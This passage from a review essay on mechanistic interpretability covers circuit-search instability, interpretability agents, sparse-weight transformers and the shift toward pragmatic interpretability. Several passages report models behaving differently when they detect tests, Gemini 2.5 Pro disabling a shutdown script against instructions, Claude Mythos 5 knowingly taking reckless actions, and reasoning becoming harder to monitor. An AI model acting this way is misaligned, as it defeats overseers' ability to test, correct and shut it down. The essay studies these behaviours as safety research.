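The circuit found also depends on the choice of settings. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from seven configurations with the median circuit for each task. On IOI, the overlap ranged from 0.071 to 1, but these circuits were tiny and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the wide range is partly due to the search failing. On greater-than, where the circuits were more accurate, the overlap still ranged from 0.086 to 1.

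One response is to keep only what remains across many choices of settings. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned a single attribution graph with several thresholds and kept the edges that appeared in every version. In a run with three thresholds, 25,478 edges appeared in at least one version and 625 appeared in all three. The 625 edges retained 78% of the graph's total influence on the output, compared with 93% for the larger set.

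This apparently large gain may not come from the consensus, because the most heavily pruned version also had 625 edges and retained 78%. If stricter pruning only removes more edges from the same graph, the edges shared by all versions are those in the smallest version, so taking the consensus is the same as choosing the strictest threshold. Parekh found that patching the consensus nodes restored more of the right answer than patching similar nodes outside the consensus, but acknowledges that edges can survive every threshold without being causally important.

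Changing the method can change the circuit found more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a signal whose total stays the same from layer to layer. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. This is partly because EAP-IG's circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks in some models.

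Low overlap means that a researcher shouldn't conclude much about a particular edge from a single search. It doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong, since the Pythia circuits for rare and common words also differed but performed the same function.

### Asking a language model what a component does

Once a search finds a circuit, someone has to work out what its parts do. In the simplest automated approach, people choose the evidence, such as the texts on which a feature is most active, and a language model writes a label. Franco and colleagues labelled signals between heads this way, with mixed success.

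Once they have an attribution graph, researchers usually sort its features by hand into groups such as "Texas". Software can do this by testing the features on short prompts, each about one concept, and grouping the features that respond to the same words. This shows when the features are active, but researchers still need interventions to find out what a group does.

Agents can take on more of the work because they choose their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including two for IOI. For each component, the agent looked at attention patterns and patching results, proposed three to five hypotheses, and chose further experiments to tell them apart. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Another language model then judged whether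 the agent's description of the component matched the published one.

The agent's descriptions were competitive with the human ones but usually didn't match them perfectly. Haklay and colleagues also gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an answer. The agent did no better overall than the model did this way, so choosing its own experiments evidently didn't help much.

Agreement with published descriptions has the same problem as agreement with published circuits. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so the agent may have lost marks for a correct answer. The agent can also gain marks without doing the analysis, since its underlying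 model had apparently memorised the answer to at least one of the tasks and could guess others from superficial clues.

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components with the same description can replace each other inside the model. This test doesn't require a human answer.

### Agents on circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of memorised answers by using 84 small transformers whose circuits come from known programs. One transformer calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP block marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer combines the marks. A language model agent gets the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, and has to explain each component and work out the task.

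Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again. At the end, it also assigns each component to one of five broad types. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Language model | Right component type | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right task | Code that ran without error |
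|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The component types are the easiest part, since an agent that always guessed the most common type would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions test understanding better, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them. The scoring was fairly strict because two language models judged each description and the lower mark counted. Their marks agreed well with those of human judges on a sample.

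The stronger models usually started with a hypothesis that fitted their observations. They more often failed later, by planning an incomplete test, writing code that didn't run, or never settling on an answer. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a published circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. This is encouraging because Llama 3 8B was not built for the test, but the agents could have already known the published analysis.

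These results may understate what agents can do now, since all of these language models have stronger successors. But the tests were easier than a full circuit study. The small transformers' circuits averaged fewer than two components, compared with 26 heads in the IOI circuit, and in both studies people had already located the components. Neither study gave human researchers the same unexplained circuits under the same conditions, so the success rates don't show how close agents are to experts.

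### What people still have to do

With all of these systems, people still decide which behaviour is worth studying and what counts as an example of it. They also write the main prompts and choose what to change in the corrupted versions. Automated methods can help group prompts by the circuits they seem to use, but someone has to decide whether the groups make sense.

People also choose the unit of analysis, the search method and the threshold, and the instability results show that these choices can determine which circuit the search finds. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled prompts, reporting how much the circuit changes and justifying the settings. A computer can repeat the search, but researchers still have to decide which differences matter for their question.

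Testing an explanation is the hardest part to automate. An agent can run an ablation, see the score fall and conclude that its hypothesis was right, even though several other hypotheses could also explain the drop. For now, it is mostly people who have to check whether the experiment could have proved the hypothesis wrong, and whether the components' roles together form an algorithm that predicts what the model will do on new prompts.

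## The case for and against more hand-built studies

Even with automated search, a hand-built study takes a lot of skilled work. Whether researchers should do more of them depends first on what the existing ones have produced.

### What the studies have delivered

Some of the best results from hand-built studies were unexpected, such as the negative and backup name movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall and colleagues discovered copy suppression when they followed up one of the negative heads. Hand-built studies also gave developers of automated methods worked examples to test their software on. Researchers learned from these studies that a small drop in performance after an ablation does not necessarily mean the ablated component is unimportant.

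All of this mainly helps people who study the insides of models. It is much harder to find a circuit that helped someone understand or fix a model they cared about for another reason.

One of the closest cases is a preliminary result from Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. It is unclear from the score alone whether the model was withholding answers or failing to find them. Building on Kamath and colleagues' work on attention, Goel and colleagues found that harm features in the keys and refusal features in the queries together make the attention heads attend less to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

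This explains a real behaviour of a commercial model, but nobody needed the repair, because it makes the model answer people who have just hinted that they mean harm. There seems to be no published case in which a circuit traced by hand in a small model led to a fix in a model people use.

### Early doubts

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers from late 2023, the sceptical side argued that circuit studies explain too little of what models do, and that the usual way of measuring this overstates how much they explain.

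To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has a loss of 10 when researchers replace everything inside it with averages, while GPT-2 small has a loss of 3 and GPT-4 a loss of 2. GPT-2 small then gets (10 − 3) / (10 − 2), or 87.5%, of the way from the averaged model to GPT-4. An explanation that recovers 87.5% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what GPT-2 small could already do. By the sceptic's rough estimate, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance leaves you with a model no better than GPT-3.5.

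The defender offered head 10.7 as the best example of a component explained on ordinary text, and the sceptic answered that safety might require "many nines of reliability". The defender replied that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably lies in a few crucial places, so an explanation could cover those and skip the rest. The defender added that models could have turned out to be incomprehensible, and that induction heads show they aren't.

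The sceptic's numerical argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that a model contains nothing dangerous, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know why a model did one particular thing.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in a May 2025 commentary, "The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability". Circuit researchers still cite it, for example in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

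### The pragmatic turn

In the August 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues proposed a milder change of direction from within the field. They compared interpretability to biology and argued that its "microscopes" were now good enough to answer many important questions. They wanted researchers to spend more time using these tools to study model behaviour and less time perfecting them. They saw both circuits and plain observation of what models do as sources of hypotheses.

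In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering and now choose problems by their likely value for the safety of advanced AI. Several of them had previously done reverse-engineering work, including the first automated circuit search and the study of copy suppression.

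They were disappointed by what the ambitious approach had achieved, and they list several obstacles. Learned features still reproduce a model's activity with large errors, self-repair makes ablations harder to interpret, and existing methods handle current models' long chains of reasoning and tool use badly. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as recognising when they are being tested.

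That behaviour is their main example. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at spotting tests. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and calculated

v = activity on the test prompt − activity on the real-user prompt

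They then subtracted this steering vector, v, from the model's activity during the tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know which components compute v. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been no use here. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a possible flaw in the result, which is that v might also contain something that causes bad behaviour. They doubt it, but it needs checking.

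To avoid fooling themselves, some interpretability researchers pair each long-term goal with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. They adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of that year, they improved how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity but learned little about whether this was useful. When they tried practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. If the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, simpler methods usually worked better, such as steering vectors or probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Circuit researchers could easily make the same mistake if they pursue higher faithfulness scores without testing whether the circuits are useful.

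Nanda and colleagues want reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several. They hold studies of models like GPT-2 small to a higher standard because the findings may be specific to those models. A circuit study can still meet that standard, since they accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task if the phenomenon itself matters.

A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen metric improves. Nanda and colleagues had partly conceded that this is dangerous. They gave the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. Such a detector would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

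### Complete understanding and sparse-weight models

Leo Gao of OpenAI is among those who still defend the ambitious goal. Their main argument is that interpretability is like fixing software. You can change settings until a program seems to work, but if you don't know why it works, you can't tell when it will stop. An explanation of the mechanism is more likely to hold for future models, or at least to let you know before a safety method fails. Critics answer that no one can hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that leaving out any part might invalidate the explanation.

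The most concrete attempt to get around this is to train models that are easier to read. Researchers suspect that ordinary models are hard to read partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discourage superposition by allowing each neuron only a few connections.

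After every training step, all but the largest weights in each matrix are set to zero. The number of nonzero weights allowed is gradually lowered, until about 1 in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

To find a circuit, they give each node an on/off switch. A node here is a single neuron or one channel of a head or of the residual stream, which is much finer than a whole head. Another round of training then sets the switches to minimise

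error on the task + penalty × number of nodes left on

Nodes outside the circuit stayed at their average value over the whole training data, which is a stricter test than using their average over prompts from the task. At the same level of error, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predict text equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes also badly damaged performance on the task.

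The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and every connection is explained. One neuron in the first MLP block is active on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head acts as a mover head, using the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value to find the opening mark and copy its type to the end of the string.

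A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. With invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.2:

| Text so far | Open brackets ÷ tokens | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 8 tokens | 1/8 = 0.125 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list, 8 tokens | 2/8 = 0.25 | Two brackets (right) |
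| Nested list, 20 tokens | 2/20 = 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray open bracket, 9 tokens | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and confirmed them in the full model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is one of the best results in the circuits literature because the researchers could predict a failure in models that nobody had traced.

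The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its value, and a later head uses the name to find that token and copy the value. Induction heads work by the same two steps. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense models share such patterns, in which case researchers could use small, readable models to learn what to look for in large ones.

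The drawbacks are severe. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match frontier models. The team had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It picked the three circuits partly because those circuits looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. Comparing 12 nodes with the 26 heads for IOI is also a little unfair, since Wang and colleagues had to work with GPT-2 small as it was already trained.

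To extend the approach to existing models, they also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights can be explained on their own in sparse models, but not in dense ones.

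### What changed in 2026

Anthropic, which was the laboratory most closely associated with tracing circuits in large models, has now moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and to find out why it happened.

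Anthropic's model reports had already included findings that depend on what a model represents, which researchers can often establish without tracing a circuit. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the April 2026 report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes steering vectors, a model that put internal activity into words, and software that flagged training transcripts on which chosen features were unusually active. In June Anthropic reported that, according to its interpretability analyses, Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception because it used attribution graphs.

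The research posts follow a similar pattern. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Agents using it beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. In its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic says attribution graphs have taught it a great deal but that such tools "don't speak for themselves". The only item in the October instalment of *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) is about reading out concepts from the middle layers rather than circuits.

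Goodfire has taken the opposite approach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study a model's own neurons and circuits directly. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which followed in November, tests how well short descriptions predict a neuron's activity. The Information reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*).

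If Cammarata is right, circuit studies of large models take much less work, because nobody has to train a readable substitute first. But the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't show how the neurons work together. For addition, researchers could describe most of the important neurons and still disagree about the method the model uses.

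The field hasn't settled the matter. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of a 2026 workshop around the debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

### How well the arguments hold up

Critics say that each study explains one narrow task. The best reply is that studying a narrow task can lead to a general finding, as it did with head 10.7, though that took a second study on ordinary text. The IOI circuit still fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes, and other circuits often fail on a new version of their own task. The criticism is therefore fair for any study that doesn't go beyond its own prompt template.

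The worry that findings from small models won't hold in larger ones is harder to dismiss. Induction and successor heads do appear in much larger models, and the long-list failure found in sparse models also occurred in dense ones. However, those dense models were about as weak as the sparse ones, and the IOI roles known from GPT-2 small are less clear-cut in Llama 2. A small model can be a good place to find a mechanism, as long as someone then looks for it in larger ones.

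Sometimes a simpler method would clearly have found the same thing as a hand-built study. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they told it that allowing shutdown did, it always complied, so they didn't need to study the model's internals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also described becoming "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works.

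But models' explanations of how they reached an answer aren't always accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of an addition included carrying the 1, but its attribution graph showed no such step. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

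This is a strong argument for looking inside models, though not necessarily for tracing circuits, because researchers can also look inside with probes and steering vectors. Tracing a circuit is worth the extra work when the question is how one step leads to another. For example, a probe could show that Haiku represents Texas, but it took an intervention to show that the answer "Austin" depends on that representation.

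The last argument is that researchers in a young science find its concepts by studying cases in detail, often before anyone can say what the concepts are for. In the comments on the pragmatic post, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but they think too many researchers already prefer it. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether a line of work is making progress.

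Circuit studies have a good record of finding new concepts. Self-repair, which the IOI study helped reveal, is now a standard reason for doubting that complete reverse-engineering is possible. But most of the named types of attention head come from studies published between 2021 and 2023, and newer ideas, such as features that make a model decline by default, have come mainly from work on features and neurons. Another study of attention heads on one template in GPT-2 small is therefore less likely to find a new concept than it would have been in 2022, although the decline may be partly because fewer people are looking.

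### Studies still worth doing

A worthwhile new study would start from a behaviour that somebody needs to understand and that simpler methods have failed to explain. The result from Goel and colleagues is a good candidate and suggests possible next steps.

The researchers should first try methods that take little work and report the results. They could ask the model to reason in writing before it answers, train a probe for the correct option, or compute a refusal vector from one pair of prompts. If subtracting that vector also restores accuracy to about 93%, they need some other justification for the detailed account of the attention heads.

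It could do so by making a prediction that rival explanations don't share, written down before the experiment. If the harmful framing works only by drawing attention away from the correct option, the model should still give the right answer when it has to write the answer out with no options listed. If the framing instead changes what the model treats as true, those answers should be wrong as well. A refusal wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, so the researchers would need to decide beforehand how to count refusals. Nanda and colleagues also recommend stating such predictions in terms of behaviour, because "this feature is causally important" is too easy to confirm.

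The prompts should vary in ways that might change the mechanism, such as the number of options, their order and the kind of harm, and the researchers should hold some back when finding the circuit. The circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. The researchers should repeat the work in models from at least two other families, looking for the same steps rather than the same heads. Automated search makes this much less work than it was for Wang and colleagues.

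It would also help to know whether circuits save researchers time. The August 2025 review suggests comparing tools by how long researchers take to get from a strange new behaviour to a correct explanation. Auditing games are one way to do this. One team trains a hidden goal into a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The game needs careful design. In an early version, the investigators had access to training data that included the suspicious documents, so a good text search could help a lot in finding the goal.
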